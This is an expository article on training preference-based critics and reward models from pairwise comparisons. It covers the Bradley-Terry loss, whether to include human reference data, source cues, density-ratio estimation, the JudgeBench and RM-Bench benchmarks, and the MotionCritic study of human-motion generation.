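# Training Preference-Based Critics on Model Outputs Instead of Reference Data

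## What a preference-based critic is and where its comparisons come from

A preference-based critic is a model that has learned from comparisons to score the outputs of a generative model, called the generator. People look at two outputs, such as two answers to the same question or two clips of an animated figure walking, and pick the better one. After training on enough of these choices, a neural network can score outputs that nobody has compared. Researchers usually call the critic a reward model when its scores are used to train the generator, and a judge when it is a language model that writes out a verdict.

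Most fields that have generators also have reference data, meaning human-made or recorded examples such as motion capture, photographs, human translations, and expert answers. Many pipelines take both items of every comparison from the generator instead of including references as examples of good work. The argument for this is that references are too easy to tell from generated work and would teach the critic little about fine differences. How good that argument is depends on how a critic turns comparisons into scores and how people use the scores.

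### Why people compare instead of rating

People find it much easier to compare two outputs consistently than to rate each one consistently, say from 1 to 10. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they showed contractors pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which was better. Each answer took three to five seconds. They also tested whether comparisons are better for training, by replacing the human with a program that used each clip's true score. On the robotics tasks, a network trained to predict comparisons did much better than one trained to predict scores, probably because the scores varied so much in size. On the Atari games, neither approach was consistently better.

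Ratings also cluster at the top of the scale. If forty films all have 10 out of 10, the ratings don't show which is best, and a critic is often needed to tell good items from slightly better ones. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *The Benefits of Diversity*, but they also note that a comparison requires holding two items in mind, which takes effort when the items are long texts or videos. By their count, most published findings favour comparisons and one study favours ratings. They propose collecting both ratings and comparisons.

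Comparisons are also useful when nobody can produce a good example. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour. No person could have demonstrated that movement with that body, so there was no reference data.

### From comparisons to scores

Nearly all critics of this kind rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, builds it in two steps. Give every item a hidden strength p, and let the chance that a beats b be a's share of their combined strength, p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). Then write each strength as e to the power of a score r, which may be any number, positive or negative. The result is

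P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any difference to a probability between 0 and 1. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' Elo points giving the expected chance that one beats the other.

To train the critic, engineers take each pair that people have judged and compute the loss

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

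then adjust the network's weights to make the average loss smaller. Suppose the critic gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 1.0. The difference is 1, and the predicted chance that A wins is 0.73. If the annotator did choose A, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is 1.31, and training pushes B's score up and A's down. With scores of 5.0 and 1.0 and a win for A, the loss would be only 0.02, which leaves little to learn from that pair.

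Adding 100 to both scores leaves their difference at 1, so the probability and loss don't change. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state more generally that two scoring functions predict exactly the same preferences if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore cannot establish that an answer to one question is better than an answer to another. Developers who need a zero point have to supply it. According to Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, some earlier language-model pipelines subtracted the score of a fixed answer to the same prompt, either written by a human or sampled from the model. If a human wrote that answer, the critic has to score human text even if it learned only from generated text.

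Real annotators don't always behave as the formula assumes. Christiano and colleagues let people declare a tie, which counted as half a win for each side. They also assumed a 10% chance that the annotator had answered at random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when one option is clearly better.

### Where the pairs come from

Nothing in the formula fixes where a and b come from. There are five possibilities that matter here.

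- Two samples of one model. The generator responds twice to the same prompt, with different random draws, and a person picks. Rafailov and colleagues describe this as the usual procedure for language models, and *SoliReward* (2025), a study of critics for generated video, calls it the dominant one there too. When the two samples are about equally good, annotators have to break the tie on taste, and the labels become noisy.
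- Samples of several models. The answers differ more in quality, and also in style. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, drew 16 answers per prompt from a range of strong models in order to write grading criteria that separate very good answers from one another.
- A reference against a sample. Often no annotator is involved, because the designer simply declares the reference the winner. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes an early case: in 2018 Ibarz and colleagues added human demonstrations to the comparisons, on the assumption that people's behaviour always beat the agent's.
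- Two references. Here an annotator has to choose, and the differences may be small.
- An item against a damaged copy of itself. The designer takes a recording, adds noise, and assumes that the original is better.

When a designer declares every reference a winner, the label and the source of the item become the same thing. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what Bradley-Terry training recovers in that situation. If winners come from one source and losers, independently, from another, the score that fits best is

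r(x, y) = log [ p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) ],

the logarithm of how much likelier item y is, for prompt x, under the winners' source than under the losers'. Say that one style of answer is eight times as common among references as among samples, and that a second style is equally common in both. The critic will give the first style a lead of log 8, or about 2.1, and predict that it wins 89% of the time, whatever a reader would think of the two. Strictly speaking the critic has made no mistake. The pairs contained information about origin, and it learned that. Quality comes in only so far as the two sources differ in quality. With two samples of one model, by contrast, both items have the same origin, and only the annotator's choice separates winners from losers.

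### What people use critics for

*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), which examines critics for generated images, lists their main uses as evaluating a generator's outputs, filtering them, and fine-tuning the generator. These uses have different requirements. For example, a critic used to measure average quality over a thousand outputs can be wrong about many of them, provided the errors cancel out.

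Critic errors matter more when choosing the best of several samples, known as best-of-N. The generator produces N answers and the user keeps the one with the highest score, so an answer that the critic overrates is the one that gets selected. *Whether or Where?* (2026) tested 13 existing reward models this way. With one of them, on a set of programming problems, the success rate at 32 samples was about 1 percentage point below its peak when Llama 3 8B wrote the answers, and nearly 18 points below when Claude 3 Haiku did. The wrong answers that scored highest were polished rather than malformed. A critic's discrimination power, meaning how reliably it ranks the better of two options first, thus seems to depend on which model wrote the outputs.

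Training a generator demands the most of a critic, because the generator moves towards whatever the critic scores highly. The standard method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fine-tune a model on good examples, sample pairs of answers from it, fit a reward model to people's choices between them, and then adjust the generator by trial and error so that its answers score higher. A penalty with weight β keeps the generator near its starting point, partly because, as Rafailov and colleagues note, the reward model is accurate only near that point. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), where r is the reward model's score for that answer.

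Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a generator without a separate reward model. The method inverts the relation in the last paragraph, so that the score is written in terms of the ideal generator instead of the other way around. The score equals β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π is the generator in training and π_ref is its starting point. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between the scores of two outputs for the same prompt, so the prompt term cancels and the generator can train directly on the pairs. DPO experiments are therefore evidence about which pairs are good to learn from, though they usually report how good the generator became, not how well a critic ranks outputs.

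Data is on-policy when the samples come from the generator being trained (the "policy"), and off-policy when they come from other models, older versions or people. Human references are therefore always off-policy. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists as an advantage of DPO that it does not depend on how the samples were generated. DPO can train on either kind, but the results can differ considerably. *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual fine-tuning, trained EuroLLM-9B on pairs of its own answers and then, with everything else fixed, on pairs from aya-3B. With its own answers, the model beat the baseline in 10 of 14 settings. With aya-3B's answers, it gained at most 1.7 points, and its scores often stayed flat or fell slightly. *CroCo* attributes the gap to the source of the answers rather than their quality, noting that aya-3B's answers had worked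 well for aya-3B itself. This evidence is only suggestive, because answers good enough to improve a small model may be too weak to improve a larger one.

Even a generator's own samples go out of date as the generator changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the critic captured only part of the true goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score, and kept repeating the same volley.

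### The argument for leaving references out, and the opposite worry

The central claim is that references may be so much better than the generator's outputs that the critic learns only an easy distinction. If every pair sets a recorded walk against a jerky synthetic one, a critic can label all the pairs correctly by detecting jerkiness. Training then doesn't require it to learn what separates two fairly smooth synthetic walks, which is the comparison it will have to make in use. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) offers this hypothesis as its reason for training only on generated movement. The claim conflates the quality gap with the source cue. The quality gap is how much better people judge one item to be than the other. A source cue is any feature, such as length, style or a characteristic artefact, that shows where an item came from but has no bearing on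 how good it is. References that were no better than the samples could still carry a source cue, and the result of Pukdee and colleagues implies that a critic would learn it.

Conversely, a critic whose training pairs held nothing excellent, or nothing real, may misjudge such items because they are out-of-distribution, unlike anything it trained on. Mahan and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry critics did about as well as specially trained judges on familiar data and clearly worse on unfamiliar data, though the unfamiliar data was a different benchmark, not human work specifically. Zhang and colleagues explain why errors about the best items do so much harm. RLHF multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), which strongly favours the highest scores. If scores run evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.2, an answer at the very top gains about 12 times as much weight as one in the middle. In their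 calculations, a critic that ranked only the best tenth of answers correctly still brought the generator close to the optimum, while one that was wrong about the best answers made performance collapse as training went on. Yet the best answers are rare among a generator's own samples. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove a related limit for DPO. In their idealised setting, a high-quality answer that never appears in the pairs becomes no likelier through training. (A real network shares its weights across answers, so some of the benefit would presumably carry over.) Better answers can be brought in from elsewhere, but Zhang and colleagues warn that a critic naively trained on a stronger model's answers may pick up their superficial features, which is the central claim again with a strong model in place of the human reference.

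## How the gap between two options changes what a critic learns

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, very easy pairs and very close pairs both carry little information, and the most useful pairs are those the better item wins about nine times in ten. This partly supports the argument against references, which is that they win too easily to help a critic learn fine distinctions. The formula also shows that a cue revealing an item's source causes separate harm, which depends less on the size of the quality gap than on whether the cue always points to the winner.

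### How much one pair can change the critic

Each training pair pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, and the slope of the loss sets the strength of the push. Write Δ for the winner's score minus the loser's. Differentiating the loss with respect to Δ gives

slope = −(1 − p), where p = σ(Δ)

is the probability that the critic assigned to the actual winner. If the critic had the pair at 50:50, the push is 0.5. If it gave the winner only 0.1, the push is 0.9. If it gave the winner 0.99, the push is 0.01, so fifty such pairs move the scores about as much as one undecided pair. When references are obviously better than samples, the critic soon reaches 0.99 on nearly all the pairs, and from then on they barely affect it.

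A strong push isn't necessarily a useful one, though. Near-ties push hard, but often in opposite directions. To see what a pair is worth, take a critic with a single weight w, which scores an item as w times its quality. If two items differ in quality by d, the better one wins with probability p = σ(w·d). A win for the better item pushes w up by d(1 − p), and a win for the worse item pushes it down by d·p. At the correct value of w these pushes cancel on average. How precisely the data fix w depends on the average squared push, which statisticians call the Fisher information:

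I(d) = p·[d(1 − p)]² + (1 − p)·[d·p]² = d²p(1 − p).

With n pairs of this kind, the standard error of the estimated weight is roughly 1/√(n·I). The true weight in the table is 1. The last column repeats the calculation for annotators who answer at random 10% of the time, the error rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed.

| Quality difference d | Better item wins | Information per pair | Pairs needed for a standard error of 0.1 | Information with 10% random answers |
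|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 | 1,700 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 510 | 0.15 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 230 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 | 350 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 | 1,130 | 0.004 |

A critic learns little about how much quality counts from comparing items of nearly equal quality. In the limiting case, *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) notes that comparing an item with itself carries no information. Pairs that one side almost always wins are also weak evidence, because a weight of 1 and a weight of 2 on quality lead to almost the same prediction. A comparison is most informative when the weight w times the quality gap d is about 2.4, where the better item wins about 92% of the time, whatever the units of quality.

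Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, derive the same formula for critics with many features, where d becomes a list of differences and the information becomes a matrix. They compare pairs with a near-certain winner to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. To test whether choosing pairs by this formula helps, they compared eight strategies for selecting which pairs to label, in batches of 125 to 1,000. Each prompt had ten model answers, and an existing reward model stood in for the human annotator. One strategy was to pick the pairs that the current critic found closest to 50:50, and another was to pick those with the largest predicted gap. A third, called D-optimal design, maximised the determinant of the information matrix, which favours pairs that differ in many ways and still have an uncertain outcome. Shen and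 colleagues scored the resulting critics on how well they ranked 500 answers per prompt and on the quality of the answer they put first. D-optimal design did best on both, and its results varied less from run to run. All the candidates were model outputs, so the experiment doesn't test human references.

The value of comparing references with model samples depends on how often people prefer the reference. If they prefer it 99.8% of the time, these pairs are a poor use of annotators' time. If they prefer it 90% of the time, the pairs are close to ideal, and better than same-model pairs on which annotators split 60:40. Developers with a weak generator are in the first situation, and those with a strong one may be in the second, so advice to avoid reference-versus-sample pairs can become wrong as a generator improves.

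### Label noise

At a gap of d = 0.5, annotators who follow the formula exactly still choose the worse item in 38% of pairs. These errors average out with enough data, but a large network can also memorise them along with learning the rule. This is one reason practitioners usually train a reward model for only one pass through the data, a practice Lambert describes.

Purely random mistakes do most of their damage to pairs with large gaps. If one answer in ten is random, pairs at d = 0.5 lose about a fifth of their information and pairs at d = 6 lose 96%. When a much better item loses, the most likely explanation is a random mistake, so the result is only weak evidence about the items. The best gap also shrinks to about 2.0, where the better item wins 84% of the time. These figures assume that the training loss allows for random mistakes, as Christiano and colleagues' did. With the plain loss,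 if the critic gives the better item a 0.99 probability of winning, a wrong label pushes the scores in the wrong direction with a force of 0.99, which is as much as 99 correct labels on similar pairs push them back.

Bias affects labels more when two answers are close in quality, because annotators then choose by taste. Suppose they prefer longer answers, and extra length is worth 1 point to them. If the longer answer is worse by 0.5 points, it wins 62% of the time, and a critic trained on such pairs will learn that the worse answer is better. If it is worse by 2.4 points, the better answer still wins 80% of the time. More data does not fix this, because the bias is the same in every pair. Switching from references to same-model pairs therefore removes one irrelevant cue but makes the labels more sensitive to annotators' irrelevant tastes.

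### One weight for quality and one for a source cue

To separate the quality gap from the source cue, give the critic two weights. Let every item have a quality q and a cue s, which is 1 for references and 0 for samples, and let the score be

r = w·q + v·s.

Readers care only about quality, so the right answer is w = 1 and v = 0.

Take reference-versus-sample pairs first. Suppose that the reference is better than the sample by 1 in three-quarters of the pairs and worse by 1 in the rest, and that the designer declares it the winner every time. The score difference is w·d + v, and the label is always a win for the reference. Whatever value v has, a larger one reduces the loss further. There is no best value, so v keeps growing, ever more slowly, for as long as training lasts. Statisticians call data of this kind separable, because one feature is enough to sort every winner from every loser.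 (Researchers have measured how nearly this holds in real safety-training data.)

Three-quarters of the pairs push the quality weight w up, and the rest push it down. Once v is large, these pushes balance where 3e^(−w) = e^w, which gives w = ½·ln 3, or about 0.55. This value depends only on how often references happened to be better in this data set, not on how much readers value quality. If references had been better in half the pairs, w would settle at 0, and if they had been better in 98%, it would settle near 1.95.

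By the time v reaches 5, the critic gives every training pair a probability of about 0.99 or more and has almost stopped changing. It can still rank samples correctly, since w is positive, but only if the samples show no trace of the cue, and in practice they do. If the cue is length, for example, some samples will be a fifth of the way from the usual sample length to the usual reference length. This adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 point to their scores, so a shorter sample must be better by about 1.8 units of quality to outrank them. Real networks probably do worse than this example because they have to learn to detect quality from pixels or words, and the training updates that would teach them to do so shrink once an easier cue has fitted the labels.

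Even if the references really are better every time and human annotators confirm it, a critic that uses only quality and a critic that uses only the cue fit the labels equally well. Which one training produces therefore depends on how easily the network can detect each feature.

With two samples from one model, s is the same on both sides and v drops out of the loss. The annotators' choices now determine w, which can approach its correct value of 1. This is the advantage of same-model pairs, but it also means v can take any value without affecting the fit. Shen and colleagues have the same problem with their matrix, whose determinant is zero when the pairs never vary in some direction. They deal with it by adding a prior, an assumption about the weights made before seeing any data. In a neural network, the starting weights and earlier training act as the prior. If they happen to imply v =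 −2, a recording that is better than a sample by 1.5 scores half a point below it, and tests on the generator's own outputs would never reveal the error.

Small differences in the cue among samples help to estimate v, but slowly. If two samples typically differ by 0.1 in the cue, each pair provides information about v of at most 0.1² × 0.25 = 0.0025, so a standard error of 0.1 takes at least 40,000 pairs. Even then, the estimate applies to a full difference in the cue only if the effect is proportional to the size of the difference.

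Reference-versus-sample pairs that people have judged are far more efficient for this purpose. If readers prefer the reference 80% of the time, each pair carries 0.16 units of information about v, and 625 pairs give the same precision, provided the quality gaps vary enough to tell the two weights apart. These figures come from a toy model with two features, but they suggest that the harm in the first case came mainly from declaring the winner in advance, and that adding a modest number of judged reference pairs to a large set of same-model pairs could determine both weights.

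### Why an accurate classifier can have poor scores

A critic trained with references as automatic winners in effect learns to classify items by source, and its best-fitting score is the log-ratio that Pukdee and colleagues derived. This score might still be useful, since an item that is far more likely among references than among samples is often a good one. But the underlying ratio, called a density ratio, is hard to estimate when the two sources differ greatly.

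Engineers commonly estimate the ratio of two probability densities by training a classifier with the logistic loss on samples from both distributions. With unlimited data this method is exact, but when the distributions differ greatly, the classifier can be almost perfectly accurate while its estimate of the ratio is badly wrong. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. In their experiments it appeared once the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio for items from the first distribution, exceeded about 20 nats (units of natural logarithm). At 20 nats, a typical item is some 485 million times likelier under its own distribution than under the other. High-dimensional data reach this divergence quickly. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) uses a test case in which two normal distributions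 lie 4 standard deviations apart in every dimension. Their divergence is 8 nats per dimension, so three dimensions are enough to pass the threshold, and a video or a page of text has thousands of dimensions.

To isolate the cause, Rhodes and colleagues built a simple case with few other sources of error. A classifier had to distinguish two normal distributions, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of one millionth. The classifier had the right mathematical form and a single parameter, which they chose by grid search. With 10,000 samples, the best-fitting parameter was still far from the true one, and the error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially. The explanation resembles the one for walkovers. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) plots the loss as two distributions move steadily apart. The loss becomes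 flatter around its minimum, so very different parameters fit almost equally well.

Their remedy is to make the task harder. They create a chain of intermediate data sets, for example by blending items from the two sources in changing proportions, train a classifier to separate each data set from the next, and multiply the resulting ratios. Neighboring data sets are similar enough that the classifier can't separate them with certainty, and the product is the ratio between the two ends. On the problem with the two normal distributions, this method gave nearly the exact answer from the same 10,000 samples. Each classifier trains on only one part of the chain but then has to score items from anywhere, a mismatch that matters for critics too. Rhodes and colleagues saw no harm from this in their experiments, but say it needs more analysis. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with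 High Discrepancy* (2023) replaces the chain of two-way classifiers with a single classifier that handles several distributions at once.

The corresponding design for a preference-based critic would use a series running from poor samples through better ones to references, and people would judge neighbouring pairs. This would keep the references while avoiding comparisons that are too easy. The result about density chasms also means that a critic's accuracy on reference-versus-sample pairs, even at 99.9%, is no evidence that its scores for outputs of intermediate quality are sensible.

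### Why accuracy depends on the pairs tested

Developers usually report a critic's discrimination power as accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it scores the better item higher. Accuracy depends on both the critic and the pairs. If a critic's estimate of the quality gap has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, it ranks 69% of pairs correctly when the true gap is 0.5 and 99% when the gap is 2.4. If the labels come from human annotators whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the labels also contain errors, and the critic agrees with 55% of them on the close pairs and 91% on the others. Even a perfect critic would agree with only 62% of the labels on the close pairs.

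Real critics vary about as much. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) ran one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, on several public benchmarks. It ranked 97.6% of pairs correctly on RewardBench, 95.0% on pairs made from RewardBench 2, 92.3% on RM-Bench and 76.4% on JudgeBench. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 language-model judges. They measured agreement with the labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The best and worst judges were 60 points apart on JudgeBench, 28 on RewardBench and under 14 on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences between chatbot answers. The judges' order also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, so a developer who picked a judge by its MT-Bench score could choose one that is nearly the worst at spotting wrong answers.

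JudgeBench and RM-Bench are harder partly because both answers in each pair come from the same model. The reasons for this design are much the same as those developers give for training on same-model pairs.

### JudgeBench

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) pairs correct and incorrect answers from the same model, GPT-4o. The team considered taking the two answers from different models, but rejected the idea because weaker models' mistakes might be too easy to spot, judges could go by each model's style, and judges tend to favour text they wrote themselves. They asked GPT-4o hard questions with checkable answers several times each, and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. They also removed answers that had failed the automatic check only because of their formatting. This left 350 pairs, of which 154 test knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42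 coding.

Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and got no credit if it contradicted itself. A judge that guessed at random each time would therefore score 25%, so a score just below 50% is still well above chance. GPT-4o scored 56.6% with a detailed prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3%, and o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, 80.9%. Reward models score each answer separately, so their chance level is 50%, and the five tested scored 59% to 64%. The best reward models had scored up to 97% on RewardBench's mathematics and coding pairs, but Tan and colleagues suspect that some had seen similar data in training, so the size of the gap between options would explain only part of the difference in scores.

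The team also built 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. On these, Claude's accuracy fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. A judge seems to have the most trouble with the mistakes of the model it is built on. This is awkward for developers, who often start from the generator's weights when they train a critic for it.

A critic trained on one model's outputs can still be useful on another's. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic called CTRL to comment on programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder, the model CTRL was built on. They rewarded a comment when the revised program passed its tests. CTRL scored 64.3% on JudgeBench, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Xie and colleagues note that this test was out-of-distribution because the answers came from a stronger model and most of the questions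 weren't about code. CTRL learned from test results rather than comparisons, so its score is only indirect evidence about preference-based critics. The result also concerns transfer between models, which may be easier than transfer to human work.

Scores on JudgeBench have risen a lot since then. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 83.4% for the best reward model in its series, compared with 62–67% for the same developers' 2024 models. Norman and colleagues recorded 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging each pair once. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) averaged over both orders and found 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 with extended thinking, 93.1% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning and 84.4% for GPT-5.6 without it. Judging once and averaging over both orders are both more lenient than the original scoring rule, which gave no credit for a pair unless the judge was consistent.

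The gain from reasoning suggests that many of these pairs are hard because the questions are hard. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that models judged the pairs about as accurately as they answered the questions themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 64.3% as a judge and 64.6% when answering. Subramanian also tested 14 small models that give a verdict without written reasoning. When he gave them a short answer written by GPT-5.6 and asked whether each response agreed with it, 11 of them reached 90% to 93% accuracy. One of these, Jev, had scored 82.3% without that answer. Those judges could tell the two responses apart and lacked only the solution, so closer training pairs would presumably do little for a critic with the same problem.

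### RM-Bench

RM-Bench tests content and style separately, so it is a fair approximation of the two-weight example. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) object in *RM-Bench* that earlier benchmarks often took the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, so a critic could succeed by recognising the strong model's style. They took both answers from GPT-4o for 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and code, except that the bad answers to 284 harmful requests came from an uncensored Llama model. In the chat pairs, the error may be a single word. For example, one answer correctly says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the other says entanglement. One reward model they tested gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but gave a longer version of the wrong one 4.66.

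Every answer exists in three styles: short, long, and long with headings and other formatting. Pairing each version of the correct answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In easy comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in normal ones the styles match, and in hard ones the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average score of nearly 40 reward models, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. The normal score is about 1.1 in log-odds, and a difference in style shifts it by about 1.1 in either direction, so a more elaborate style affected this critic's choices about as much as correctness did. On hard comparisons in mathematics, it picked the correct answer only 28.4% of the time.

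The weight on style can also have the opposite sign. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model used as a critic, scored 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones, so it leaned towards plainer answers. Two critics with similar accuracy when styles match (74.7% and 67.6%) can thus behave in opposite ways when styles differ, as one would expect if the training pairs had left the weight on style undetermined. The published scores don't establish this as the cause, since the two models also differ in architecture and training data.

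Scores have improved here too. The best model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* averages 96.0% over the three levels, up from about 70% for its 2024 predecessors. In Subramanian's tests, GPT-5.6 without reasoning scored 88.4% on a sample of the pairs, but its score fell 11 points when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. Most of the small models fell between 15 and 33 points.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether scores on close pairs predict how useful a reward model is in training. They took four reward models that differed only in their preference data, used each to train a language model, and compared the results on mathematics, code and safety tasks. Performance on these tasks had a correlation of 0.55 with RM-Bench scores and 0.21 with RewardBench scores. With so few reward models, neither correlation is statistically significant (p = 0.07 and p = 0.51). Both benchmarks also leave out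 human-written answers, so a critic's results on them don't depend on the weight that determines how it scores human work.

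## Human motion: a critic trained only on generated movement

One research team deliberately trained a critic without recordings of real people, and it still did reasonably well when tested on such recordings. Nobody trained a second critic with recordings included, so this result doesn't confirm the argument against references. In the one direct comparison between generated and recorded clips, people also usually preferred the generated clip.

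### The hypothesis

In *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (ICLR 2025), Haoru Wang, Wentao Zhu and colleagues introduced MotionPercept, a data set of human choices between generated clips, and trained a critic on it called MotionCritic. The data set contains no recordings. In an appendix, they hypothesise that options "from the same synthetic distribution" produce the most robust and generalisable critic, and they suspect that recordings could make the choice too easy. They cite InstructGPT, a 2022 language model from OpenAI, as a precedent.

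This amounts to two predictions. The first is that a critic trained on same-model pairs separates generated clips better than a critic whose training included recordings. Testing this requires training both kinds of critic, and the team trained only one. The second is that a critic trained on same-model pairs still works on data unlike its training set, which can be tested with that critic alone. Nearly all the team's evidence concerns the second prediction.

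### How people chose between clips

Most of the clips came from MDM, a diffusion model, which produces a movement by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. One version of MDM was trained on HumanAct12, recordings of 12 everyday actions such as walking and drinking, and another on UESTC, which covers 40 kinds of exercise. A smaller set of clips came from FLAME, which generates movement from written descriptions. For each prompt, the team generated four clips with the same model, changing only the random noise. Each clip was 60 frames long, or 2.5 seconds.

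Ten annotators watched the four clips side by side, without seeing the prompt, and either picked the most natural one or answered "all good" or "all bad". The guidelines listed faults that ruled a clip out, including stuttering, impossible joint angles, hands sunk into a leg, and bodies that drift instead of walking. An inspector rechecked a tenth of each batch and sent the whole batch back if too many answers broke the guidelines. The annotators answered 18,260 questions about 73,040 clips and declined to choose a clip in only 418 questions, or 2.3%.

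To measure agreement, the team gave 312 of the questions to all ten annotators. They were unanimous on 82%, and any two of them agreed about 90% of the time. Wang and colleagues take this as proof that the labels are reliable, which seems fair. It also suggests that the quality gaps were large. If two annotators agree 90% of the time, each gives the usual answer about 95% of the time, so the favourite beats any single rival at least that often. That is above the 92% at which a pair is most informative. This generator was producing plenty of easy choices without recordings, although the hypothesis treats easy choices as a danger that recordings would introduce.

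### From one choice to three pairs

Each answered question becomes three training pairs, in which the chosen clip beats each of the other three. Four clips can form six pairs, but the three pairs among the losing clips go unused because nobody ranked them. The critic therefore gets no direct comparison between a mediocre losing clip and a terrible one, and has to learn their order from how each compares with winning clips. The three training pairs also come from a single decision, so they carry less information than three separate judgements would.

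FLAME's clips are steadier but less varied, so annotators picked the worst of each four instead of the best, and that clip loses to each of the other three. *PP-Motion* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a later study that reuses the data, counts 17,521 groups of clips from MDM and 201 from FLAME. At three pairs per group, the MDM clips give 52,563 pairs, exactly the number that Wang and colleagues report for MotionPercept, so their figure seems to cover MDM alone. FLAME would add 603 pairs, which the team kept for testing.

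MotionCritic receives each frame of a clip as 24 joint rotations and the body's position, in a standard format called SMPL, with no images. *Quality assessment of 3D human animation* (2025) points out that the team trained and evaluated the critic only in this format. The network is a small three-layer transformer called DSTformer. Some of its attention links the joints within a frame, and some links each joint across frames. It outputs one score and is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

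The critic started from random weights, so it had no earlier exposure to recordings. But MDM learned from recordings and its clips imitate them, so a recorded walk is new to the critic but similar to the clips it trained on. Good results on recordings would be more surprising if the generator had been cruder.

### Accuracy on generated clips

The table gives the share of pairs in which each measure agreed with the annotators. All figures are from Wang and colleagues.

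| Measure | What it uses | Held-out MDM pairs | FLAME pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MotionCritic | Human comparisons | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| Person-ground contact | A rule about how the body meets the floor | 71.8% | 69.8% |
| Acceleration | How abruptly the joints move | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| Joint absolute error | Distance from a recording of the same action | 62.7% | 58.4% |
| MoBERT | An earlier model trained on ratings of 1,400 clips | 49.4% | 52.4% |

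The critic beat the best hand-made rule by 13 points on MDM and nearly 12 on FLAME. Distance from a recording did poorly, and the team explains that a recording shows only one of many acceptable ways to perform an action. This problem is separate from the one in the hypothesis, because recordings can be a poor reference for measuring distance and still be useful for people to compare.

The critic's accuracy ranged from 94% on walking to 78% on eating. On sitting, it scored 86%, below the person-ground rule's 90%. Combining the critic with four hand-made measures in a small network raised accuracy only from 85.0% to 85.2%, so the critic seems to have learned most of what those measures capture.

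These scores come from a random split of the data, so the same annotators' choices appear in both the training and test sets. In a stricter test, where no annotator appeared in both sets, accuracy fell to 80.1% on MDM and 79.2% on FLAME. These lower figures are probably better estimates of how well the critic predicts a new viewer's choices.

### Where the wrong verdicts fall

The hypothesis concerns fine distinctions, so errors on close pairs matter most. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between the critic's scores for the two clips in each test pair. The gap averaged 4.75 points when the critic correctly preferred the better clip and 1.84 when it preferred the worse one. About 35% of the wrong verdicts had a gap below 0.73, compared with 9% of the right ones.

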